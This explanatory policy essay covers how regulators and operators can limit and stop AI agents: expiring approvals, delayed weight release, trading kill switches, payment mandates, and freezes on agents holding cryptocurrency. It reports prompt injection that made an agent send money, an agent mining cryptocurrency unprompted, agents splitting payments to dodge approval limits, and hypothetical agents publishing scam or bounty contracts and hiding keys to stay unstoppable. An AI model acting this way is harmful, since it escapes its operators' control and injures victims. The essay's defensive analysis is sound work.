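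When a permission expires, the developer has to justify continuing, whereas a regulator that wants to end a permission with no expiry date has to collect evidence and act. Directive 2001/18 limits the initial consent to market a genetically modified organism to ten years. To renew it, the company must apply at least nine months before the consent expires and submit its monitoring results. A company that applies on time may continue selling until the authorities decide, so a slow regulator does not force it off the market.

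A ten-year permission would be far too long for AI. *Why we should regulate AI before deployment*, from the European think tank CFG, argues that safety tests may lose their relevance if a model keeps learning after deployment, or because capable agents create situations that nobody tested. A one-year permission that ended early if the developer changed the model substantially would suit AI better. Renewal should depend on new evidence from use, since the regulator would learn nothing new from an application that repeats the original tests.

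A deployment can continue after its permission expires. When consent for a modified crop lapses, the company must stop selling the seed, but plants that have already spread remain. Similarly, expiry can end a developer's right to offer a hosted model but cannot remove downloaded copies.

Zittrain proposes something closer to a technical limit in his 2024 *Atlantic* article, *We Need to Control AI Agents Now*. He argues that agents should have standard ways of winding down so that they do not run indefinitely. This would help with an agent whose operator has forgotten it or gone out of business, because nobody would have to find it and order it to stop. In the interview he recalls the Morris worm of 1988, a program that spread across the early internet much further than its creator intended. Experts could remove it fairly easily because the network was small and they ran most of the machines.

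An agent program can enforce an expiry date by refusing to continue, but whoever controls the program can remove the date. Credentials that expire are more reliable, because the company that issued them will reject them whatever the program does. A payment mandate, which records an agent's authority to spend money, can expire in the same way. For agents that control machinery or provide essential services, expiry must leave the system in a safe state, with enough warning beforehand for someone to renew the authorization or take over.

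Approvals that expire have two common problems. Renewal can become a formality, especially if many businesses depend on the system and the regulator has few staff. It can also give officials regular leverage over a company that has offended them, though published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce this. It is harder to keep renewal from becoming a formality, and a regulator that cannot review renewals properly would do better to require them only for a small number of high-risk systems.

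### Delaying the release of weights

Publishing weights is the clearest case of an irreversible deployment. A developer can usually postpone it and still give the public access to the model by offering a hosted service first, then publishing the weights if no serious problem appears. In the earlier example, immediate publication is worth 22 and a service that can be withdrawn is worth 42, so immediate publication would have to bring another 20 in benefits during the delay to be equally good.

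Those benefits can be substantial. Hugging Face relied on a freely downloadable model to investigate the July attack. Researchers also need access to weights to study how models work. Cohen accepts this, but argues that if a model poses a real risk to society, researchers should study it in a contained setting. In a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio points out that there are many levels of access between publishing everything and publishing nothing. During the delay, for example, a developer could let approved researchers examine the weights on secured computers.

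A model that has been safe as a hosted service may not be safe to publish. While the developer hosts the model, it can block dangerous requests and close abusive accounts, but once the weights are published, anyone who has them can remove the safeguards or retrain the model for another purpose. Independent testers should try both before publication and measure what the altered model can do. They should also compare it with models that people can already download, since withholding the weights achieves little if equally capable models are available.

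A delay may be worthwhile even if it reveals nothing new about the model, provided others use the time to prepare. If a model is good at finding software flaws, companies can use the hosted version to repair their systems before attackers get an unrestricted copy. Suppose these repairs reduce the possible harm in the example from 100 to 40. The hosted service still provides the early benefit of 10, so publishing later is worth 34 (10 + 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 40), compared with 22 for publishing now. Without the repairs, publishing later is also worth only 22, so a regulator that delays publication for this reason should check that companies are making them.

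## What limits should apply when AI agents trade and pay for others?

Stock markets have long dealt with software that can spend a firm's money faster than anyone can follow. Their regulators require limits that apply before an order leaves the firm and a way to cancel orders afterwards. AI agents that buy, pay and invest pose a similar problem, but their payments may not pass through a single broker or exchange that could apply the limits.

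### Where to stop a trading order

A firm prepares an order and sends it to an exchange, where it waits until someone takes the other side. The trade is then complete, and the firm holds a position. It either owns shares that may fall in price or has sold shares it did not own (a short position) and must buy them back later at whatever the price is then.

In the United States, the main duty falls on the broker, which must check orders before they reach the market. The Securities and Exchange Commission's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule. A broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls designed to block erroneous orders, including duplicates, and orders that would take a customer or the broker itself over a preset total. According to an article on Mondaq, the broker must keep "direct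 and exclusive control" of these checks, so a customer whose trading program goes wrong generally cannot raise its own limit. The rule covers shares, options, bonds and crypto assets that legally count as securities, according to *Market Access Rule*, a guide from FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, but it does not cover an agent that pays invoices.

The European Union also requires firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of the unexecuted orders they have sent, at every trading venue they use. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) calls this "kill functionality". It sets out the details under MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), an answer from the EU's markets regulator, describes the function as essential for orderly markets. A firm must also know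 which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, since otherwise it could stop one faulty program only by cancelling every order.

Kill functionality does not affect completed trades, which the regulation covers separately. A firm needs a plan for managing any remaining positions, and it must be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), a trading venue must be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders if the member is technically unable to do so, if the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or if the venue or a regulator has suspended trading. It can also cancel completed trades if its own systems malfunction. Circuit breakers pause trading for everyone. In the United States, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 share index during the day normally stops the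 stock market for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes it until the next day.

| Control | Who acts | When it applies | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Market Access Rule | Broker | Before the order reaches the market | Earlier orders and positions |
| EU kill functionality | Trading firm | After sending, before execution | Positions |
| EU venue's kill function | Exchange | After sending, before execution | Positions, and orders at other venues |
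| Circuit breaker | Exchanges | When prices move too far | Everyone's positions |

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million because of a faulty software update. The Market Access Rule was already in force. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied, the fault was in a program that split customers' large orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market.

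Knight had stopped using one function of this program in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the part that counted completed trades and stopped the function when an order was complete, and nobody tested the old code again. The 2012 update was supposed to replace that code, and it reused the same software setting to switch on a new function. A technician failed to install the update on one of the eight servers, so the setting there switched on the old function, which could no longer detect when an order was complete.

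From 8:01 am, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff did not act on them. After the market opened at 9:30, the faulty server turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders. Over about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. When it stopped, it owned about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold short another $3.15 billion, and cancelling unexecuted orders would not have reduced either position.

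Knight's senior staff noticed almost immediately that an internal account was filling with unexplained positions. The account had a $2 million limit, but it was not enforced automatically, and staff had to remember it because the monitoring screen did not display it. The screen also issued no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight's positions grew by an average of about $148 million a minute, so an automatic $2 million limit would have taken effect in roughly a second.

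Staff also made things worse when they suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly. This activated the old function on those servers too. The SEC concluded that technical staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Knight could have disconnected first and looked for the cause afterwards, but it had no procedure for doing so.

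Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The penalty was small compared with the trading loss, which itself gave other firms a strong reason to check their controls. The failure was more in Knight's compliance than in the rule, which required the automatic limits that Knight lacked. A regulator writing a similar rule for AI agents would need to test the limits, because Knight's own reviews had found its controls adequate.

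### How much an agent can lose before it stops

A simple formula puts a ceiling on the damage:

Maximum exposure = permitted spending rate × time needed to stop + losses on positions still open

If an agent is allowed to spend $50,000 a minute and its operator needs four minutes to stop it, the agent can spend $200,000 in that time, not counting any losses on open positions. Halving either the spending rate or the stopping time halves that amount.

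The time needed to stop an agent runs from the first wrong payment to the last, so it includes noticing the problem and deciding what to do. At this rate, the agent would spend about $29,000 in the 35 seconds that OpenAI's emergency stop can take, and $7.5 million in the two and a half hours that OpenAI's staff needed in September after an automatic stop failed. Operators should therefore measure the time in unannounced drills, including at weekends, rather than take it from the stop mechanism's specification.

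The last term should not repeat losses the formula has already counted. If the agent buys $200,000 of shares outright, the formula already treats the whole price as lost. But if the agent borrows, it can lose more than it spends. Suppose it uses the $200,000 as a deposit on $1 million of shares, and their price falls 30% before anyone can sell them. The loss is $300,000, or $100,000 more than the agent spent. A short position can also lose more than its original value, because a share's price has no ceiling. An agent that may trade with borrowed money or sell short therefore needs a limit on its positions as well as on its spending.

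A total budget limits how much an agent can spend before its operator notices a problem. With a budget of $100,000 a day, the same agent could not spend $200,000 in four minutes. The budget has to cover all of an operator's agents together, because twenty agents that each stay within the $50,000 limit could spend $4 million in that time. The Market Access Rule applies its thresholds to a customer's total for the same reason.

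Two other ideas in the European trading rules would suit AI agents. Before deploying an algorithm, a firm must set limits on its orders, its positions and the number of venues it uses. The firm must also cap the number of repeated executions. When the system reaches that cap, it switches itself off, and only a designated member of staff can turn it back on.

The company holding the money, rather than the agent program, should enforce an agent's limits, for the same reason that a broker must control its customers' limits. This is straightforward if the agent has one bank account, but harder if it also has two cards and a cryptocurrency balance, because no company sees the total. The operator could restore a single point of control by funding all of them from one account with a fixed daily transfer.

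### What a payment mandate does

Several technology companies are developing ways for agents to pay. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, is based on digitally signed payment mandates. Suppose a company wants an agent to buy printer ink from either of two shops for up to $300 an order until the end of January. Under the design as announced, the company signs an "intent mandate" with these conditions. The agent can then create a "cart mandate" for specific items at a specific price, provided they meet the conditions. If a person is present, that person approves the cart instead. The payment network also receives a separate record showing that an agent was involved. The signatures let the shop and the bank detect whether anyone has altered the terms.

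The amount is the easiest condition to check, but a limit per order does not restrict the number of orders. If the agent buys ink for $290 fifty times, every order is within the mandate and the company has spent $14,500. A shop sees only its own sales, so the bank or card issuer would have to keep the running total.

Limits on purpose are harder to enforce. A shop can confirm that an item is printer ink, but a bank usually sees only the seller and the price. A signature also cannot show that the agent chose sensibly. In *SoK*, a review of the security of agents in commerce, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn that an attack on a model's reasoning can later lead to an unauthorised payment. For example, hidden text on a web page might persuade the agent to buy from a fraudulent seller. If the mandate does not name the permitted sellers, the purchase could satisfy all its conditions.

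Expiry is simple because everyone who checks the mandate can read the date. Revocation is harder because they have to find out that the customer has cancelled it. A bank that checks a central record before each payment could enforce a revocation at once, but a seller relying on a signed copy might not know the mandate had been revoked. Short mandates reduce this problem, since one that must be renewed daily stays usable for at most a day after a failed revocation.

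Permissions that are reasonable separately can also defeat a mandate when combined. If one agent may add suppliers to a company's approved list and another may pay anyone on it, together they can pay anybody. Companies already give these jobs to different employees, but they should not assume that using two agents provides the same protection, particularly if both run on the same model and read the same misleading email.

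Mao and colleagues found these protocols at very different stages in early 2026. They described AP2 as a proposal without a widely adopted reference implementation. The most mature, the Machine Payments Protocol from the payments company Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo, was already in use. It can open a session in which the agent pays small amounts for a service from a deposit made in advance. If the agent cannot top up the deposit itself, the deposit also caps its spending. Under another protocol, x402, a website answers an agent's request with a demand for payment, and the agent pays and repeats the request without human authorisation. The spending limit then has to be set in the agent's wallet or the account that funds it.

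### Which payments can be reversed

A customer can dispute a card payment, for instance if the goods never arrive, and the card issuer may recover the money from the seller. A customer in the euro area can generally reclaim an ordinary direct debit within eight weeks without giving a reason. An instant bank transfer is usually final unless the recipient agrees to return it. A confirmed cryptocurrency transfer is final too, and with a self-custodied wallet there is no bank to ask for help.

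Mandates could make some disputes harder for customers to win. If an agent orders the wrong goods under a valid mandate, the seller can produce a signed record showing that the customer authorised the purchase. That is fair to the seller, but it means customers should not rely on their right to dispute card payments to cover an agent's mistakes.

Payments can also be designed to stay reversible for a while. In escrow, a third party holds the money until the seller has delivered. The Agent Commerce Protocol, from the crypto company Virtuals, does this and uses another agent to judge whether the work meets the agreed terms. Mao and colleagues point out that this gives attackers a new target, because whoever controls the judging agent can release the money. Some agents trade without escrow or verification, and the proposers of a related standard reported more than $3 million in such payments,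 although nobody has audited that figure.

A holding period is simpler. If a bank delays an agent's transfers for ten minutes and the operator needs four minutes to notice a fault and stop the agent, the operator can cancel every transfer made after the fault began, much as a kill function in trading cancels unexecuted orders. The delay would be too long for stock trading or for buying a train ticket at the station, but few businesses need to pay a new supplier within seconds.

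Regulators could therefore set lower limits on payments that are harder to reverse. For example, an agent might be allowed to spend $5,000 a day by card but only $200 by instant transfer, unless the bank holds the transfer before sending it. A large company would need higher limits. A single limit for all payment methods would either block safe payments or allow too many irreversible ones.

### What financial regulators have said

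Financial regulators have mostly issued general guidance on AI agents and left firms to set the numerical limits. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, cannot issue binding rules. In October 2025 it examined how authorities could monitor the use of AI, especially firms' reliance on a few outside suppliers, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB issues fourth AI report* (2025).

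The following June, the FSB's draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) covered agents in more detail. It warned that agents could take unauthorised actions that would be difficult or impossible to put right. An agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps and make an error in any of them. The draft also warned that firms using the same models, data or infrastructure might behave alike, which could worsen a fall in prices or a shortage of buyers.

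The FSB was firmer in the final version, published on 15 October 2026. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB called more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses and told firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. The FSB also sensibly dropped its earlier advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees". An employee who may approve payments of up to $10,000 normally understands that splitting a $30,000 payment into four is cheating, whereas an agent may treat it as a way to finish the task. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports the FSB's view that an agent's capabilities can change when it gets new tools or prompts. A firm should therefore review an agent's spending limit whenever it gives the agent a new tool.

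In Britain, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that AI trading could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike under stress. It also said a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises firms' conduct, said in September 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones. Those rules can still cover AI agents, because the FCA's Consumer Duty concerns outcomes for customers, whatever technology a firm uses.

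US regulators have also adapted existing guidance. In December 2025, FINRA warned brokers that agents might act without human approval, go beyond what the user intended and leave a trail that is hard to audit. For banks, SR 26-2 has replaced SR 11-7 as the supervisory guidance on the risks of relying on models. According to *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), SR 26-2 keeps the principle that a bank must manage the combined risk of models that interact.

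Existing rules work reasonably well for a bank's own trading agent, which already has to pass through a broker's controls. They leave a gap when a small business gives an agent its card details, because the business is not a financial firm and has no duty to set a limit. The card issuer is better placed to set one, and regulators could require it to offer a separate card or account for agents, with a low default limit that the customer can raise.

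### Human approval at machine speed

Nobody can approve individual actions at the speed of automated trading. Knight made almost 1,500 trades a second. The FSB's draft says that real-time human monitoring of agents' decisions becomes impractical as the use of agents grows, and that firms may need other AI systems to help with it. Those systems can catch patterns that a fixed limit would miss, but a monitor based on the same model as the agent might make the same mistakes, so firms should use it in addition to a fixed limit.

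Approval is more realistic for payments, provided the agent asks rarely. A person who spends 30 seconds on each request can review 960 in an eight-hour day. If an agent makes 10,000 payments a day, that person could review fewer than a tenth of them, and would probably be paying little attention by the end. The FSB lists automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too readily, among the reasons human oversight fails. A rule that sent only 50 payments a day for approval would give the reviewer almost ten minutes for each.

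The bank or payment company should decide which payments need a person's approval, because a mistaken agent would fail to refer its own mistakes. It should base the decision on facts it can see for itself, such as a new recipient, an irreversible payment method or an unusually high total for the day. The total matters because an agent could otherwise stay below a $1,000 threshold by making several payments of $999. If nobody answers a request for approval, the payment should not go ahead.

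People are more useful before and after the rapid activity than during it. They can set the limits in advance, and after an automatic stop they can find the cause before allowing a restart. Automatic limits will sometimes stop an agent that is doing nothing wrong. For most payments, the result is an invoice paid late. In trading, a false alarm can leave a firm unable to reduce a risky position, so the designated person has to be available whenever the market is open.

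Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, expects agents in finance to remain supervised assistants or tightly limited trading tools in the near term. That is plausible for regulated firms, which have a lot to lose, but less certain for individuals using freely available software. Mao and colleagues describe projects that already let agents manage cryptocurrency without approval for each transaction.

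### When many agents stop at once

A halt that protects one firm can hurt the market if many firms halt together. Markets depend on liquidity, the ability to buy or sell without moving the price much, and automated traders supply much of it. If they all withdraw their offers to buy, the remaining sellers have to accept much lower prices. The price drop may then trigger other firms' limits and remove more buyers.

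Something like this happened on 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission found that many automated systems had paused when prices moved sharply, as they were designed to do. Some trading firms then withdrew, and some shares briefly traded for as little as a cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. A large automated sale started the fall, and the pauses deepened it.

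The same afternoon also provided evidence in favour of halts. An automatic mechanism stopped trading in the main share-index future for five seconds, and its price began to recover when trading resumed. If many firms stop trading at once while the market stays open, sellers may have to sell to the few remaining buyers. Pausing the whole market prevents this, so simultaneous halts by firms are most dangerous when trading itself is not paused. A pause is only a partial answer, because people who cannot sell in one market may sell in another that is still open.

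The EU requirement to shut down an algorithm without causing disorder applies to each firm separately, and no firm can see when its competitors will stop. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues, who work at the bank Santander, show in general terms why separate checks may not be enough. In their lending example, several automated systems each mark applicants down for uncertainty and treat everyone with the same resulting score alike. Every system passes its own fairness check, yet together they approve fewer people with short credit histories, even if they are equally creditworthy. The example does not show how often such a gap would arise in a stock market. Gong's model links shared infrastructure and similar agents to lower liquidity, but he has not yet tested the full model against market data.

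Firms would be less likely to withdraw all at once if they stopped trading at different thresholds. Suppose ten firms supply equal shares of the offers to buy. If all of them stop after a 5% fall in price, a fall of that size would remove every offer. If their thresholds were instead spread evenly from 3% to 12%, the same fall would stop three firms and leave 70% of the offers in place. A regulator should not prescribe the spread too exactly, because a firm with a high threshold takes on more risk for the benefit of the others. It could begin by collecting firms' thresholds in confidence and checking whether too many are the same.

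Firms could also slow an agent down or restrict it to trades that reduce its positions. This avoids leaving a firm stuck with a large holding, as Knight was, but if many agents reduce similar holdings at once, they will all be selling. Shared models make that more likely, and a fault at the provider could stop all the agents that use its model, regardless of their thresholds. Regulators could test both situations in a joint exercise in which firms simulate losing the same model during a sharp fall in prices.

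## What can regulators do about AI agents that hold their own cryptocurrency?

A bank can delay or refuse an agent's payment, and a card issuer can cap what the agent spends in a day. Neither can do so if the agent pays from a self-custodied wallet, a cryptocurrency account controlled only by the person or software that holds its key. Regulators then have to find someone else involved in the payment who can stop it.

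### A payment with no bank in it

Cryptocurrency balances are entries in a blockchain, a shared ledger that many independent computers copy and update. A wallet has a public address, which works like an account number, and a private key, which works like a password. To pay a supplier $100 in ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, an agent uses its private key to sign a message giving the supplier's address and the amount, then sends the message to the network with a small fee. Computers called validators check the signature and the balance, then add the payment to the ledger. They do not check who is paying or why. After that, only someone with the supplier's key can send the money back.

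Mistaken transfers are as final as thefts. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm* (Marino and Juels, 2025) cites an agent called Lobstar Wilde that tried to send a $100 tip but instead sent tokens worth $450,000. In another case, an attacker slipped commands to the agent AIxbt and got it to send $100,000 in ether.

What regulators can do depends largely on who else has the key to the agent's wallet. An operator that keeps a copy can empty the wallet at any time. A wallet can also require two signatures, one from the agent program and one from a person, so the agent cannot spend alone. But some developers now run agents in trusted execution environments, sealed parts of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. If the program generates its key there and never reveals it, the owner can turn off the machine but cannot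 take the money.

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold its own balance and pay it out under fixed rules, so it can do some of a bank's work. Some contracts are mutable, meaning someone can change or disconnect them. Nobody can alter or remove an immutable contract, including the person who wrote it, but someone still has to call it and pay a fee each time it runs.

### Harm after the agent has gone

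Marino and Juels argue that these properties create new kinds of AI harm, which they call autonomy, anonymity and automaticity. In their main example, an operator tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings, and the agent publishes a smart contract that runs a pyramid scheme. Autonomy means nobody can remove the contract or reverse the payments. Anonymity means investigators may not be able to link the contract to the agent, or even tell that an AI system was involved. Automaticity means the contract pays anyone who meets its conditions, so people who would never trust the agent might still work for it. In a more extreme version, the agent bets on a politician's death and publishes a contract offering a bounty, which could pay an assassin long after someone had shut the agent down.

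Halting the agent, then, may not end the harm. Pyramid schemes run by people have already continued despite official orders to stop. In 2020 the Philippine regulator told the promoters of Forsage, a scheme built on smart contracts, to stop, but they kept promoting it. In 2022 the SEC accused them of raising more than $300 million.

Forsage had promoters, though, and a contract cannot recruit anyone. If an agent that advertised its own pyramid scheme stopped running, new victims would have to find the scheme through old web pages or other people, and it would probably fade. A bounty could last longer because it needs only one taker. But the contract would need confirmation that someone had met its conditions, usually from an oracle, a service that supplies outside facts to a blockchain. If an identifiable company runs the oracle, a regulator can order the company to stop supplying facts to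 that contract.

The evidence that agents will behave this way is still thin. Besides the mistaken tip and the attack on AIxbt, Marino and Juels cite an agent that Alibaba researchers found mining cryptocurrency without instructions. Only the mining case supports the fear that agents will seek money on their own, and no agent in the three cases published a fraudulent contract. Critics might also say that these are familiar blockchain crimes, now committed by AI agents. Marino and Juels reply that agents can work on a larger scale and pursue intermediate goals that nobody gave them. That is a good reason to expect more of the same crimes, but it does not establish their claim that the harms are "categorically new".

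Marino and Juels would treat the mere ability to use cryptocurrency as a dangerous capability. This is too broad for a regulatory test because any program can create a wallet in a fraction of a second. They also propose testing whether agents tend to create scam contracts or hide their transactions, which would give regulators more information. Developers would have to run such tests even on agents without a wallet, since an agent may learn to get one.

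In their 2026 survey, Allen and colleagues attribute the danger of "unstoppable autonomous agents" to combining AI agents with decentralisation and cryptocurrency. They explain that cryptocurrency lets an agent open accounts and move money without identifying anyone, and that trusted hardware can hide the agent's key. Blockchains are also hard to shut down, and Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade. But the model still has to run on somebody's computers. Allen and colleagues also repeat a complaint that many projects are "decentralized in name only", so a regulator should check who can still change a supposedly unstoppable system before giving up on stopping it.

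### Sanctions on Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service that hides the connection between the sender and the recipient of a cryptocurrency payment. A user deposits a standard amount, such as 100 ether, in a smart contract called a pool and receives a secret code. Whoever has the code can later withdraw 100 ether to a new address. If five people have made the same deposit, an observer cannot tell which of them is withdrawing. The developers could originally change the pools, but in 2020 they permanently gave up that power in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants.

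In August 2022 the U.S. Treasury (2022) sanctioned the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash, saying that people had used it to launder more than $7 billion since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking organisation. The $7 billion probably includes a lot of lawful money, since a court later said that nearly a quarter of the money sent to mixers in 2022 had links to laundering. The sanctions prohibited Americans from dealing with the Tornado Cash website and 37 smart contracts, at least twenty of which were immutable.

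The pools kept running, so anyone with an internet connection could still use them, and the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money. But companies that obeyed US law acted at once. Circle, which issues the dollar-based token USDC, froze about $75,000 of its tokens at the sanctioned addresses.

The sanctions could also make the mixer less useful to criminals, even if it keeps running, by driving away the other users they hide among. If the number of matching deposits in a pool falls from 1,000 to 100, the chance of guessing the right one rises from 0.1% to 1%. But most of the people who leave because of sanctions will be law-abiding users, who will lose the privacy the mixer gave them.

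Six users sued, and in November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled for them. The emergency-powers law behind the sanctions lets the president block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest. Judge Don Willett (2024), in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, wrote that property must be something a person can own, and that nobody could own the pools because nobody could control them or exclude anyone from using them. The Treasury had also argued that the pools were contracts or services, both of which its regulations count as property. Willett answered that a contract needs two parties and that the pools were only tools for providing a service. The lower court had compared the pools to a vending machine, which, unlike the pools, has an owner who can unplug it.

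In January 2025, a Texas district court ordered the Treasury to reverse its sanctions on Tornado Cash, according to The Block's *Treasury Department lifts sanctions on Tornado Cash* (2025). Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision* reports that the Treasury lifted them on 21 March, citing "novel legal and policy issues". Roman Semenov, one of Tornado Cash's founders, remained under sanctions.

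The ruling still leaves the Treasury some power over AI agents' money. A person can own the ether in an agent's wallet, even if no one can own a contract that it passes through. If a foreign operator owns the money, the Treasury could still order Americans not to deal with that wallet. If the agent has no operator, the government would first have to show that some foreign person has an interest in the money. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* adds that the court's reasoning probably does not protect organisations that keep some control over their networks.

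The ruling creates an incentive for developers to give up the power to stop their software, because doing so may put it beyond the reach of sanctions. Willett acknowledged this problem and left it to Congress. Congress could extend the law to cover immutable contracts, but that would only prohibit people from using them.

### Prosecuting the people behind the software

Besides imposing sanctions, authorities can pursue the people involved in a technology, as Money Laundering Watch's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Designation of Tornado Cash Immutable Smart Contracts* (2024) points out. A Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev, one of the Tornado Cash developers, of money laundering in 2024, and he appealed. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another developer, Roman Storm, of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jury could not agree on charges of conspiring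 to launder money and to violate sanctions, according to Protos' *Jury finds Roman Storm guilty of 1 of 3 counts in Tornado Cash trial*.

Prosecutors then asked for a retrial on those two charges in October 2026. At a hearing in April, the judge did not decide whether to acquit Storm, as Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* reports. His lawyers argued that maintaining a lawful tool does not make him an accomplice of the criminals who use it. The prosecution said he had helped money launderers and profited from them.

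A prosecution like Storm's may deter other developers, but it cannot change the pools. It would also be harder to bring if an agent had written the contract, because the person most closely involved would be the operator, who might have asked the agent only to make a profit and never seen the code.

### The action against Ooki DAO

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, faced a different problem with Ooki DAO. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group whose members vote on how to run a project, usually with tokens that anyone can buy. Ooki DAO ran a set of smart contracts that let people bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. The DAO took over the contracts in 2021 from a company called bZeroX, whose founders said the change would protect the service from regulators.

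In September 2022 the CFTC fined bZeroX and its founders $250,000 in a settlement and sued the DAO for offering illegal trading and failing to check customers' identities. The DAO had no office or directors to receive the court papers, so the CFTC delivered them through the help box on the DAO's website and a post in its online forum. The judge accepted this, and nobody came to court to defend it. In June 2023 he ruled that the DAO was a "person" under the law on derivatives trading, fined it $643,542, banned it from trading and ordered it to shut down its website.

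The judgment did not remove the smart contracts from the blockchain, and a skilled user could in principle still call them without the website. But closing a website cuts off ordinary customers, most of whom cannot write their own requests to a blockchain. This tactic should work equally well against an agent's pyramid scheme, which needs a steady supply of ordinary customers, but it would do little against a bounty aimed at professional criminals.

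Ooki DAO's members could obey an order to stop because they could vote to change its contracts, whereas nobody could have switched off the Tornado Cash pools. Before ordering anyone to stop a contract, a regulator should find out whether the contract still has a working control key and, if so, who holds it.

### Where a freeze still works

Stablecoins are the most useful point of control. These tokens are designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar, and most of the large ones are issued by a company that holds the matching dollars. The company controls the token's smart contract, which can include a list of blocked addresses. The contract rejects any attempt to move tokens from a blocked address, even with the right key. If Circle, which issues USDC, blocks an address, that address cannot receive USDC either. Blocking the contract of a pyramid scheme that accepts only USDC therefore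 stops the scheme from taking more money, without any change to the scheme's own code.

The GENIUS Act, a US law on stablecoins passed in July 2025, requires issuers licensed under it to be technically able to freeze, seize or destroy their tokens or prevent their transfer, and to obey lawful orders to do so. An order must identify the tokens or accounts with reasonable particularity and be open to appeal. US exchanges will be allowed to offer a foreign company's stablecoin only if the company can and will obey these orders too. The Act takes effect on 18 January 2027 at the latest.

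An agent can create a new address faster than a court can issue an order naming the old one. A regulator would need to know whether a single order may cover every address that receives money from a particular wallet. If each new address requires a new order, an agent could keep moving its money to addresses that no order covers indefinitely.

Regulators can also act through exchanges that convert cryptocurrency to ordinary money. Allen and colleagues describe US guidance from 2013 that treats exchanges, but not ordinary users, as money transmitters. Exchanges therefore have to identify their customers, and they can freeze accounts because they hold the keys.

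Suppose an agent's pyramid scheme takes in $1 million in stablecoins, and the agent then tries to move most of the money out of reach. The table ignores fees.

| What happens | Where the money is | Does a freeze work? |
|---|---|---|
| Victims pay in $1 million in stablecoins | The scheme's contract | Yes, the issuer can block the contract |
| The agent withdraws $800,000 | The agent's wallet | Yes, if the issuer knows the address |
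| It swaps $500,000 for ether | The agent's wallet | No, ether has no issuer |
| It sends the ether through a mixer | A new wallet | No, and the money is harder to trace |
| It sells $100,000 of the ether | An account at an exchange | Yes, if the exchange recognises the source |

If the issuer acts before the swap, it can freeze the full $1 million. If it acts at the end, it can freeze $500,000 ($200,000 left in the contract and $300,000 in the agent's first wallet). The exchange may be able to freeze another $100,000, but the remaining $400,000 is out of reach until the agent spends or converts it. The issuer could also block the address that received the stablecoins in the swap, but this could freeze the money of traders uninvolved in the fraud.

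A freeze can therefore save much of the victims' money without stopping the agent, because the remaining $400,000 could pay for years of computing. An agent that can pay for its computing in ether may never need an exchange. Marino and Juels add that an agent could choose exchanges and stablecoins with weak identity checks, as human money launderers already do.

Sometimes a mixer leaves regulators another point of control. The new wallet needs ether to pay the withdrawal fee, but sending it ether from the old wallet would link the two. Many Tornado Cash users solve this with relayers, third parties who pay the fee and deduct it from the withdrawal. Relayers are optional, but regulators can identify and pursue some of them, which would make careless agents easier to trace.

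### Contracts with a pause function

A developer can write a smart contract so that it stops on command. The contract stores a setting, either "running" or "paused", and checks it before doing anything else. Whoever holds the pause key can change the setting. The pause should normally block new deposits but allow withdrawals, so that customers can still reach their savings. If a thief is emptying the contract, however, the pause has to block withdrawals as well.

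The EU's Data Act of 2023 requires such a mechanism in smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements, although the European Commission proposed dropping the requirement in November 2025. A similar rule for financial contracts would help with lending and trading services whose developers obey the law, but not with the pyramid scheme in the example, because an agent committing fraud has no reason to include a pause function. No one could add the function to an immutable contract later.

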